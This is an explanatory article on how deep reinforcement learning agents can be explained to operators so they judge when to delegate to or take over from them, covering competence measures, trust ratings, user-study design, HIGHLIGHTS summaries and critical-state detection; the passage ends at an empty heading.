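# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents to end-users so they understand what the agents can and cannot do

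## Why people need to know what a reinforcement learning agent can do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts on its surroundings, called the environment, and after the environment changes, it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such agents have matched human experts in several games, and engineers have since used them to control part of a particle accelerator and, during test flights, a fighter aircraft.

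Most people who work with a reinforcement learning agent did not build it. A shift operator or a pilot has to judge when to let the agent act and when to step in, but the agent does not come with a description of its strengths and weaknesses. Research on explainable reinforcement learning tries to provide one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in this field. Some offer global explanations, which describe the agent's behaviour as a whole, and others offer local explanations, which explain a single choice in a particular situation. Either kind can be accurate and still leave an operator unsure whether the agent will manage the next job.

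### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) defines this process by five parts: a set of states, the situations the environment can be in; a set of actions; a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward R(s, a); and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

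*Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls* (Whitfield, 2026), for example, describes an agent that manages the generators on land drilling rigs. The state includes the rig's power demand and the status of its generators. At each step the agent can add a generator, remove one or keep the same number, and the reward reflects fuel use and smooth operation.

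The rule that maps each state to an action is the policy, written π. A deterministic policy has one fixed action for each state, while a stochastic policy has a probability for each action. Learning aims for the policy with the largest expected discounted return, where the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to this sum.

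Two quantities turn up in nearly every explanation method. The state value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent keeps to its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy after that. A trained agent holds only estimates of them, and the estimates can be wrong. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects its estimate after every step:

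Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The expression in the outer parentheses is the difference between the new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update corrects.

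When there are few states, the Q values fit in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Most real tasks have far too many states for this, or states that vary continuously, so a neural network replaces the table. The network takes the state as a list of numbers or an image and outputs values or action probabilities. A deep Q-network (DQN) approximates Q this way; other algorithms train one network for the policy and another for the values.

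Replacing the table with a network makes it harder to find where an agent is weak. With a table, it is easy to count how often the agent visited each state, as Sequeira and Gervasio did for the simpler, table-based agents in their 2020 study. A row with hardly any visits is a sign that the agent may be weak there. A network has no row for each state and uses the same weights to produce every output. It returns an action in the same format whether a situation is familiar or unlike anything in training.

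### Why the trained policy holds no reasons

Delayed reward is a large part of what makes these agents hard to understand. Suppose a corridor takes three moves to cross, with a reward of 10 for the last move and none before it. After the first successful walk, Q-learning raises only the value of the last move. On the second walk, the middle move also gains value because its update includes the value of the move that follows it. On the third, the first move gains value too. With γ = 0.9, the three values settle at 8.1, 9 and 10. Someone who then inspects the middle move finds a value of 9 and a reward of zero, with no record that the 9 comes from the reward at the exit.

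Sequeira and Gervasio note that a trained agent selects actions by applying its policy, without reasoning about its future. The policy contains at most a preference for some actions over others, with no record of how that preference arose. Important actions may carry no positive reward of their own.

The information an outsider can extract from a deep agent depends on its algorithm, and *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) groups this information by algorithm family. Policy-gradient methods give a probability for each action, and value-based methods give the estimated value of a state (V) or of an action in a state (Q). Model-based methods add a prediction of the next observation and reward. Distributional methods give a distribution of possible values instead of a single number.

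An agent's action probabilities and values mostly don't measure its reliability, though they are easy to read that way. A probability of 95% for an action means that the policy will choose it 95 times in 100, not that the action will work that often. Values are measured in units of reward, which can be hard to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, Wulff and Lasheen (2026) trained a controller at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with a reward of +100 for reaching the target beam quality and a small penalty for every step before that. A value in those units combines the chance of reaching the target with the time it takes to get there, and an operator probably wants to know the two separately.

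### Who needs to know, and what they can do about it

An end-user is a person who operates, supervises or relies on the agent, and who doesn't need to know machine learning or work with the code. End-users can delegate a job to the agent, watch it work, take over partway, or refuse to use it. Developers can also change the agent. For example, the CERN team noticed that the agent controlling voltage sometimes settled on a poor setting. They suspected a mismatch between simulated and measured bunch lengths, so they removed those lengths from its input and retrained it, which an operator on shift could not have done.

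Developers and operators need to respond differently to the same fact about an agent. If it fails from a bad starting position, a developer can add a component that improves the start, while an operator can set the machine up by hand before switching the agent on. Papers do not always distinguish between these audiences. The abstract of *IXDRL* offers insights to agent designers, while its introduction discusses directing end-users towards appropriate intervention. Some projects have no end-user. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which applies a checklist to several projects, one entry on what the human overseer sees is marked "not applicable" because the only people involved were those who trained the agent.

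For an end-user, an agent's competence means how well it does its task and the conditions under which it succeeds or fails. Sequeira and Gervasio call much the same thing aptitude in 2020 and competency in 2023, and they insist that it include both capabilities and limitations. The limitations may come from training or from how the agent is built, such as a sensor that misses part of the scene.

People who know what an agent can and cannot do can rely on it appropriately, which means using it where it does better than the alternative and stepping in where it does not. An agent that succeeds three times in ten is worth using if the person at the controls would succeed only once in ten. Even a very good agent is a poor choice if the person would do better. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) sketches how this might work for small satellites. Operators would first approve each action individually,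 then hand over only the categories of decision they had come to trust the agent with. This part of the work is a plan that nobody has yet carried out.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of jobs in dry conditions and 30% in wet ones. A human succeeds in 60% either way, and 80% of jobs are dry. (The figures are invented.)

| Who does the job | From dry jobs | From wet jobs | Overall success |
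|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always | 0.8 × 90% = 72% | 0.2 × 30% = 6% | 78% |
| Human always | 0.8 × 60% = 48% | 0.2 × 60% = 12% | 60% |
| Agent when dry, human when wet | 72% | 12% | 84% |

A manager who sees only the averages, 78% for the agent and 60% for the human, will give the agent every job and end up six points below what splitting the jobs would achieve. The agent's average also depends on how often the weather is dry. If a rainy season cuts the dry share to 30%, delegating every job yields 48%, well below the human's 60%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Splitting the jobs still yields 69%.

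The 84% figure holds only if the person always recognises a wet job beforehand. If they mistake one in five wet jobs for dry and one in five dry jobs for wet, the overall figure drops to 78%, which eliminates the whole benefit of knowing about the weakness. An explanation of competence therefore has to name conditions that a person can recognise at the moment of choosing. A driver can use "fails when the road is wet", but not "fails in a certain region of the network's internal representation", even if it is true.

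### The case for competence tools, and the case for plain testing

Sequeira and Gervasio, of the research institute SRI International, argue that knowing an agent's competence helps people make three kinds of decision. The first is whether to delegate a task, which requires grounds to think the agent will choose well under the conditions it will meet. The second is whether to intervene while the agent is working. An operator who sees signs of unfamiliar or risky circumstances could step in before damage is done. The third is how to train the agent further. This falls mostly to developers, who can direct practice or guidance to the situations that need it.

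One objection is that testing could provide all this information. Developers could run the agent many times in each condition, record the success rates and give them to the operator. The example above needed only two numbers for the agent and one for the human, and getting them didn't require inspecting the network. In *IXDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio grant that developers can gather performance statistics before deployment, but reply that human collaborators need a more complete understanding of the agents if they are to accept them. So far this is only an assertion. The 2023 paper trained deep agents on three simulated tasks and computed measures from them, without any users. The 2020 paper did test people, who watched short video summaries, but its agents were not deep networks.

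Success rates by condition help only if someone has thought of the right conditions. At CERN, two agents each reached their targets in all 50 of their simulated test episodes. On the real machine they worked only when they started near suitable settings, because they observe the beam at the end of the process, and large errors are visible only earlier. A table of simulator results would have shown 100% success and no sign of this limit. (Even within the simulator, 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.) However, the team found the weakness through further testing on the real accelerator, without an explanation tool.

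An operator also can't use a success rate to tell whether the job in progress will fail, because the rate is a forecast for a whole class of jobs. If nine in ten dry runs succeed, knowing the rate doesn't help the operator spot the one that will fail. A signal from inside the agent could help, provided that it tracks failure.

The strongest practical support for plain testing comes from a chemical plant in Japan. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes how ENEOS Materials automated a purification tower where operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Engineers trained the model on a simulator of the plant and checked its behaviour. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. If recommendations came as often as the old adjustments, operators saw around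 17,000 of them. The model got direct control only after this, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active, and operators can stop it at any time. Its first long run lasted 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product, and the company reports more than four years of routine operation since.

The article calls for some caution because the equipment maker Yokogawa sponsored it and the facts come from a talk at Yokogawa's own conference. The agent also probably did not use a deep network. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) lists high-purity butadiene distillation, the process at the ENEOS plant, among the uses of a Yokogawa algorithm called FKDPP. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* expands the name to Factorial Kernel Dynamic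 Policy Programming, which suggests a kernel method (one that works from measures of similarity between data points) rather than a deep network. Explanation played some part, since the engineers sent the model back for more training whenever its behaviour was hard to explain, but the operators seem to have learned what it could do by watching it for half a year.

Testing an agent under each condition seems to be enough when the conditions are few, easy to name and decided before the job starts. A tool that explains what the agent can and cannot do has to help in other ways, by revealing conditions that nobody thought to test or by warning users during a run while they can still act. A fair evaluation would compare the tool's users with users who already have the table of success rates.

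### What supervisors of working controllers see

The CERN controller is the clearest deployment of deep reinforcement learning under human supervision in 2025 and 2026. It works in the Proton Synchrotron, which prepares beams for the Large Hadron Collider. Radio-frequency systems split each incoming bunch of protons into twelve, starting with a three-way split that is slow and awkward to tune by hand. An image-processing network makes a rough first correction. One deep reinforcement learning agent then refines the phases of the radio-frequency systems, and another refines a voltage. From 2023, staff started the controller on demand. Since March 2025, it has also been available in an autonomous mode, in which it monitors the beam and acts whenever quality falls below a set threshold.

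Wulff and Lasheen report that operations staff could fine-tune those thresholds. The published logs track the controller's quality scores, the spread of bunch intensities and lengths, and whether the controller was online. Wulff and Lasheen also replaced the original quality scores in the thresholds, partly because the new ones relate more closely to familiar measures of the beam. All of this information concerns results, and they describe no display of the agents' confidence, the starting conditions from which the agents tend to fail, or their success rate by type of beam.

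This controller may not need an explanation. The machine measures the beam after each cycle, so staff can see if the controller fails. Over three months of operation, the controller restored degraded beams within ten steps, often in a single step. However, operators have to learn about its known limitation from the developers. The models assume fixed voltage programmes, and any substantial change to these would require new simulations and retraining.

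Whitfield's 2026 article covers trials on nine rigs in 2023 and 2024 of a system from the drilling contractor Patterson-UTI. A deep Q-network recommends when to start or stop a generator, and the driller sees a pop-up to accept or dismiss. The article doesn't mention any confidence figure or track record shown with the advice. This is a little surprising, because many drillers had disabled or overridden the automatic shutdowns of an older rule-based system after it shut generators down just before demand rose again.

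With the new agent, drillers ignored 5.9 fewer recommendations a day and generator shutdowns fell by a median of 2.3 a day, while the average number of generators running barely changed. Patterson-UTI interprets this as a sign of better-timed advice, which may well be right. But the agent also issued fewer alerts, so drillers had fewer to ignore, and we can't tell from the number of ignored recommendations whether drillers were rejecting bad advice and following good advice.

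Where a mistake could kill someone, the published safeguard is a person who can take back control. Helsing (2025), a European defence company, announced two test flights in which its reinforcement learning agent flew a Gripen E fighter against another Gripen flown by a human pilot. A safety pilot could take over from the agent at any moment. The company's release does not specify what warning, if any, the safety pilot received when the agent was nearing the limits of its competence.

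Displays that would do this exist mainly as designs and research systems. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* lists planned screens in its checklist entries, including each drone's proposed path, figures for confidence and risk, and a warning when an agent is stuck and needs a fail-safe. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project, lists reinforcement learning agents, an operator interface and an alarm function among the parts of its assistant for electricity grids. LF Energy, an open-source organisation, promises that the assistant will show how uncertain its recommendations are. The project's protocols for user tests assess workload, trust and user experience, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's record of research results, but an operator could score well on all of these without knowing where the agent fails.

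## What users can learn about an agent, and how their understanding is tested

A person can understand some things about an agent and misunderstand others. For example, an operator may know that the newer of two agents is better without knowing whether either is good enough, or predict an agent's next move without knowing whether it will work. The table lists six things a user may learn about an agent, with a typical question for each and the facts researchers can use to score the answer.

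| What the user may know | Typical question | Truth for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is better | Which of these agents would you pick? | Each agent's average result |
| How good one agent is | How many jobs out of ten will it complete? | Its success rate over many runs |
| Where it succeeds and fails | Will it succeed from this starting point? | The outcomes of runs from that point |
| What it will do next | Which action will it take here? | The action its policy chooses |
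| What goal it pursues | Which of these goals did its training reward? | The reward function used in training |
| When to step in | Would you take over now? | Outcomes with and without a takeover |

### Finding a right answer to score against

Predictions of the next action are the easiest to score, because researchers only have to run the policy. In *RACCER* (2023), for example, each user studied ten game states and the action the agent chose in each, then predicted its actions in a test. The score was the share of correct predictions.

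Testing whether users understand an agent's goal takes more preparation. Researchers write several reward functions, train an agent on each, and ask users to match an agent to a plain description of its goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses this kind of test to compare explanations.

Researchers can check users' answers about an agent's competence against the agent's record. Sequeira and Gervasio, whose table-based agents played the video game Frogger, asked viewers in which regions of the screen each agent "needs more practice", and compared the answers with the number of deaths in each region. They also asked viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that each agent could reach advanced levels. It's hard to say which rating is correct for an agent that reaches level 2 on average. A question about how many tasks out of ten the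 agent will complete has a clearer answer.

Decisions to step in are the hardest to score. If an operator takes over and the job succeeds, nobody knows whether the agent would have managed it alone. In a simulator, researchers can save the state at the moment of decision and run the simulation from there many times, with and without the takeover. Stepping in was the right decision if it led to success more often.

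### Why one kind of knowledge does not bring the others

Users may be able to predict an agent's actions without knowing how well it performs. For example, if a controller shuts down a generator whenever power demand falls below a fixed level, an operator could predict every shutdown without knowing which ones are mistakes, since that depends on how demand changes next. A passenger may know that a self-driving car nearly always arrives safely but be unable to predict when it will change lanes. Users may also know an agent's goal without knowing whether the agent can achieve it.

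*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) tested two of these kinds of knowledge with deep agents. The agents moved towards a goal through a simple grid of four connected rooms, and did well only when they started in a particular room. Online workers each watched ten clips of an agent. One group saw randomly chosen clips, a second saw clips containing moments when the agent strongly favoured one action, and a third saw clips that began after a separate program had steered the agent into a wider range of places.

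Some participants then saw the agent start in a room where it usually fails, and had to pick its real behaviour from three videos. Others had to predict whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point.

| Clips shown | Picked the real behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Strongly favoured actions | 15% | 64% |
| Wider range of places | 36% | 69% |
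| Expected from guessing | 33% | 50% |

Clips from a wider range of places significantly improved people's ability to recognise the agent's behaviour, but only to about the level of guessing. They made no significant difference to predictions of success. Each agent in the prediction test could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, a person who always answered "it will fail" would have scored 75%, which is higher than the 69% reported.

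The 4% is far below chance, so the random clips seem to have misled people. The clips showed an agent doing well in its familiar room. One of the two wrong videos showed a successful run, and many viewers probably chose it. Frost and colleagues noticed that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The groups were small (10 people each for the behaviour test and 17 to 21 for the other), and the two tests used different agents, so the columns are only loosely comparable.

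Ranking agents and rating them can also come apart. Suppose two agents succeed in 40% and 30% of jobs, and a user believes the figures are 90% and 80%. The user will pick the better agent every time. But if a human would succeed in 60% of jobs, the user will also hand over work that the human should have kept. Sequeira and Gervasio found a split of this sort with their simpler agents. After clips of moments when the agents were sure of their choice, viewers' judgements of which agents could reach advanced levels came close to the true ranking, with a divergence of 0.09. For one of those agents taken alone, the divergence was 0.91. (Both scales run from 0 to 1, but they use different formulas.)

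### What a single trust rating hides

Studies often measure trust with one overall rating. The invented agent from earlier does well in dry jobs, which make up 80% of the work, and badly in wet ones. Three users state their trust in it as the success rate they expect.

| | Dry jobs | Wet jobs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's record | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Ana expects | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Ben expects | 78% | 78% | 78% |
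| Carla expects | 75% | 90% | 78% |

All three would probably tick the same box on a five-point trust scale, and their overall trust matches the agent's record exactly. Yet Ben is wrong about wet jobs by 48 points and Carla by 60. Their mistakes about dry jobs cancel this out. For Ben, the overall error is

0.8 × (78 − 90) + 0.2 × (78 − 30) = −9.6 + 9.6 = 0

The average absolute error is 19.2 points for Ben and 24 for Carla. If a human succeeds in 60% of wet jobs, Ana will keep those jobs for a human, while Ben and Carla will give them to the agent and halve the success rate. Researchers can detect such errors by asking users for a separate estimate in each condition. They also have to measure each person's error, because if half the group overrates the agent by 20 points and half underrates it by 20, the group's average estimate is exactly right.

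### Testing what people can do

An objective measure compares users' answers or actions with a known truth, such as the agent's record. A subjective measure uses users' ratings of their own understanding, confidence, trust or satisfaction. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *XRL-Bench* (2024) instead use "objective" for measures that need no people, such as fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches the policy. An explanation can therefore pass an "objective evaluation" without any user having seen it. *XRL-Bench* defends such measures partly on the ground that relying heavily on human judgement may reward explanations for being persuasive.

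Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also distrust ratings but still want to test explanations with human participants. They argue that most researchers in the field measure fidelity and performance without running user studies. Those who do tend to collect self-reported ratings, often with a standard questionnaire used without much grounding in survey design. The ratings can change with the wording of a question or the mix of participants. Researchers then call an explanation successful without testing whether it served its purpose for its intended audience.

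This is a position paper, and it includes neither a user study nor a count of its own to back these complaints.

Gyevnar and Towers propose to measure whether an explanation changes what people do, a property they call actionability. They illustrate their tests with a small game world in which the agent controls a soldier who should protect farmers from skeletons. For debugging, which covers checks before deployment and investigations of faults afterwards, they suggest:

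- **Next action:** The user predicts the soldier's next move or moves. This is easy to check, but it may be easy to guess, and it reveals little when a task takes thousands of steps.
- **Goal:** The user chooses among descriptions such as protecting the villager, only killing skeletons, or dying as soon as possible. Researchers have to train an agent for each goal.
- **Sub-goal:** The user predicts what the soldier is trying to do over the next few moves, such as crossing the nearest bridge. This suits long tasks, but there is no agreed way to establish the true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label it by hand.
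- **Change of action:** The user picks the change to the scene that would make the soldier act differently, such as moving the villager closer. Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing.

For people and agents working as a team, suggested measures are the quality or quantity of completed work and the number of conflicts, such as two team members blocking each other or attempting the same job. Time taken can be a supplementary measure, though it is noisy.

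They also recommend a comparison group that receives no explanation, because people may do well by guessing or using general knowledge. In some studies, this group could instead be told only the agent's next action. A drawback of the prediction tests is that they rule out explanations that contain the answer. An explanation that names the agent's next action may be just what an operator needs, but it makes a next-action test pointless.

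The proposals have a larger gap for end-users who want to know what the agent can and cannot do, because none of the debugging tests has users predict whether the soldier will succeed. A user could correctly predict every move and name the goal without judging whether the farmers will survive. The team score depends on such judgements, but it also depends on the user's own skill and can improve without any explanation, as Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge. Asking users directly about the agent's success in specified conditions, as Frost and colleagues did, would fill this gap.

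### Ratings against test scores

Evidence from outside reinforcement learning suggests that satisfaction is a poor substitute for understanding. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise chess puzzles with a computer that recommended moves. One group got no explanations. A second got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. A third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. They conclude that most explanations, whatever their quality, make users more satisfied than no explanation does. They therefore recommend that researchers compare a new explanation with an empty one and check whether it helps people choose better actions.

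*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a similar result for an agent that taught people about Social Security decisions. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with test performance, and users were satisfied with empty explanations. Both studies used software that taught a subject, and people learning chess may judge an explanation differently from people deciding whether to rely on a machine. But the results undermine any claim that users' liking an explanation shows that it works.

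Ratings can still supply information that test scores lack. Suppose two users each answer six questions out of ten correctly. One is confident about only those six, so she knows when to look for more information. The other is confident about all ten and will act on four mistakes. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to collect confidence ratings because a user with strong false beliefs may be worse off than one who received no explanation. They add that ratings can help show whether people will adopt a tool. Operators may switch off even an accurate display if they find it too tiresome.

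Users' comments can also help explain a poor result. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants queried a system about an agent driving among other cars. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraints in a query. Participants complained in their comments about the number of options and the complex interface, but many said they understood it much better after some exploration. These comments suggest that users needed practice or a simpler interface, which a low score alone would not have shown.

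Researchers can test users' understanding and collect ratings from the same people. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for simulated search-and-rescue robots, counting correct answers and collecting ratings of understanding, satisfaction and trust.

### Trust ratings in two studies from 2026

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) turns records of an agent's play into graphs. In the strategy game MicroRTS, an arrow shows how the number of one kind of unit affects the number of another. For example, more barracks lead to more ranged units. The graphs imitate the policy's behaviour but do not recover its neural network's computations.

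Eight experienced strategy-game players answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. All eight answers were correct with a graph and four of eight without one, although in the condition without a graph players could look back at earlier states and see a score for each feature's contribution to the decision. If each player answered one question per condition, as the totals suggest, four players did better with the graph and none did worse. Chance would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight, and Zhang and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. One sample question asked which type of the agent's units an increase in enemy heavy units would affect first, which is close to what the graph's arrows show.

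The players also rated three statements about trust from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act in accordance with the explanations, 4.00 for being able to anticipate the agents' next moves, and 4.75 for the explanations being consistent with the agents' strategies. None of these statements concerns how well the agents play, so an agent that lost every game in a predictable way could still get the highest ratings.

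Zhang and colleagues don't compare the trust ratings with the agent's results or with the accuracy of the graphs. They did measure something close to that accuracy in a computed test on a reduced version of the game, where predictions from the graphs matched the agent's actions 86% of the time. The trust statements also covered only the graphs, not the alternative display, so the ratings cannot show that the graphs increased trust.

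*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) records a deep agent's actions over 1,000 episodes and fits a simpler model to them, such as a decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action. In the study, 50 participants received a tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and had to find its action in four states. The researchers scored the answers against the tree, not the deep network, so a correct answer shows that a person can follow the tree. The tree checks features, which are numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen. These have no stated meaning, so a participant could find the right action without knowing whether a ghost was nearby. The published questions are also hard to reconstruct, because they list values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the worked example for the same tree checks features 13, 7 and 11.

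A simplified model can match most of an agent's actions and still not show how well the agent performs. Qian and colleagues compared models on a simulated moon landing, in a test that did not involve users. One tree chose the same action as the deep agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return. Another simplified model matched the agent in 73% of states and earned almost twice the agent's return.

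The paper describes a "trust calibration" task in which participants watch paired clips of the original and simplified policies and rate their trust in each. In the study as reported, however, participants answered the four questions and then rated their overall trust in the tree on a five-point scale. The questions did not show them whether the tree's actions scored points. Calibrating trust normally means matching it to reliability, which requires a measure of reliability. Qian and colleagues had performance data but do not compare the ratings with it. On Ms. Pac-Man, the tree earned almost exactly the same return as the deep agent, so a well-calibrated user should have trusted the two about equally.

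## Showing the moments where the choice of action matters most

An agent can take thousands of actions in one run, and a viewer learns little from most of them. A self-driving car, for example, may sit in traffic for an hour. A behaviour summary reduces a recording of the run to a few short clips. To make one, a program runs the agent in a simulator, scores every state, keeps the few highest-scoring states and the steps around them, and drops near-duplicate clips.

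The moments people see depend on the score used to select them. Some scores measure how much the choice of action matters. Such a score is low on an empty highway, where drifting slightly left or right makes no difference, and high when the vehicle in front brakes hard and the car has to slow down at once. Other scores measure things like rarity or uncertainty, and Sequeira and Gervasio used scores of this kind for their Frogger agents.

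### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their method to the videos that sports scouts prepare of players, except that the clips should show failures as well as successes. Their algorithm scores the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions available in s. This is the gap between the agent's estimates for its best action and its worst. Suppose Pac-Man stands next to a ghost, and the agent values running away at 300 and running into the ghost at 20. The importance is 280. In an empty corridor the two values might be 305 and 300, which gives an importance of only 5.

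With the settings from the experiments, the algorithm works like this:

1. Run the agent and compute I(s) at every step.
2. Add the state to the summary if the summary has fewer than five clips. If it is full, add the state only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, and discard that clip.
3. Let the agent play ten more steps, then save the last 40 states as the clip, so that viewers see what led up to the moment and what followed.
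4. Wait until 50 states have passed before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Continue for 50 simulated games.

The waiting period has a cost, because a state that scores even higher but comes within those 50 steps never gets in.

The most important moments of a game are often alike. Suppose a full summary holds three clips: two escapes from ghosts, scoring 280 and 270, and one power pellet, scoring 90. The agent then meets another ghost in a state that scores 285. HIGHLIGHTS compares this score with the lowest in the summary and removes the pellet clip, which leaves three escapes. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the new score with that of the clip most similar to the new state, so the new escape can replace only another escape and the pellet clip stays.

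This protects only clips already in the summary. If a new kind of moment scores 90 and the most similar clip in the summary is an escape that scores 270, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects the new moment. The variant also needs a way to measure how similar two states are, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that describe them.

Saulières describes later work that combines these clips with saliency maps, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds a breakdown of the agent's expected reward. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline for testing written summaries.

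### What viewers learned about three Pac-Man agents

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Each computed its action values as a weighted sum of seven features of the game, not with a deep network.

In the first experiment, 40 online workers watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which one should play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. Each worker compared all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the opening clips of a run.

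The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with opening clips. (If 60% of people chose correctly with random clips, for example, 78% would with HIGHLIGHTS.) However, HIGHLIGHTS was significantly better than random clips only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips. Opening clips misled people about the weakest and strongest agents. Amir and Amir suspect this happened because the strongest agent took more risks early in the game, which made it look reckless to viewers.

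The second experiment, with 48 people, tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It helped with the hardest pair, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Many participants pointed out that one clip showed the 200-game agent getting eaten. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made no significant difference for the other two pairs. This time plain HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents much more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

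Both experiments tested only whether people could tell which agent was better. Participants didn't have to estimate an agent's score or say where it would fail, and clips of extreme moments are a weak basis for such estimates. If one clip ends with Pac-Man getting eaten, the viewer can't tell whether that happens in one in five such encounters or one in fifty. Amir and Amir acknowledge this and recommend that summaries also convey how likely each situation is.

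### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wrote *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* with supervisors in mind who must decide whether to use a robot at all and when to take control from it. They call a state critical if a few actions are much better than the rest, and offer two ways to find such states.

The value-based definition counts a state as critical if

max Q(s,a) − mean Q(s,a) > t

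where the mean gives every action equal weight and t is a threshold. The left side is the agent's estimate of what it would lose, on average, by taking one random action instead of its best one.

The entropy-based definition uses the policy's action probabilities, and counts a state as critical if

−Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) < t

The left side is the entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. For four actions, the entropy is highest, at 1.39, when all are equally likely. It is 0.17 if one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Low entropy means the agent strongly prefers one action.

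A strong preference for one action doesn't always mean that the choice matters. Standard training can produce a policy that picks one action almost every time, even where all the actions are equally good. Every state would then count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method that rewards the agent for the randomness of its actions (entropy) as well as for its return. The agent learns to vary its actions where this doesn't lower its return. They still found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy in ways that don't affect its behaviour.

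No single threshold suits every task, because Q values are measured in units of reward, which differ between tasks. In the value-based test, setting t too low includes trivial moments, and setting it too high leaves out dangerous ones. For their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues used a fixed share of states instead. They recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical 10%, sorted these 1,000 states into ten groups of similar states, and showed users the most critical state from each group.

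### When the scores disagree

In state A, a drone hovering beside a power line can move in four directions. Three are equally good, and the fourth hits the line. In state B, a car reaches the last exit before a long detour, and only one of its four actions takes the exit.

| Score | A: values 10, 10, 10, −10 | B: values 10, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum minus minimum | 20 | 10 |
| Maximum minus mean | 5 | 7.5 |
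| Best minus second best | 0 | 10 |

The maximum minus the minimum is how much the agent would lose by taking the worst action, so a high score means that at least one action would be very bad. The maximum minus the mean is how much it would lose on average by acting at random, so a high score means that most of the alternatives are poor. HIGHLIGHTS would show the power line before the exit, while the value-based test for critical states ranks the exit first. With a threshold of 6, that test would leave out the power line. Ranking by entropy also puts the exit first, because a policy that chooses evenly among the three safe directions in A has an entropy of 1.10, close to the maximum, while a policy that always takes the exit in B has an entropy of 0.

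The last row of the table shows the variant of the HIGHLIGHTS score that Amitai and Amir (2021) used as their baseline in *I Don't Think So*. It gives the power line no weight, because the drone's second-best action there is as good as its best.

These differences grow with the number of actions. Huang and colleagues divided their car's steering into 200 settings. If 199 settings are worth 10 and one is worth −10, the maximum minus the minimum is still 20, but the maximum minus the mean is only 0.1. However, Amir and Amir point out that when there are many actions, the worst may be one the agent would never consider, so a large gap between best and worst may mean little.

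### Knowing when to take control

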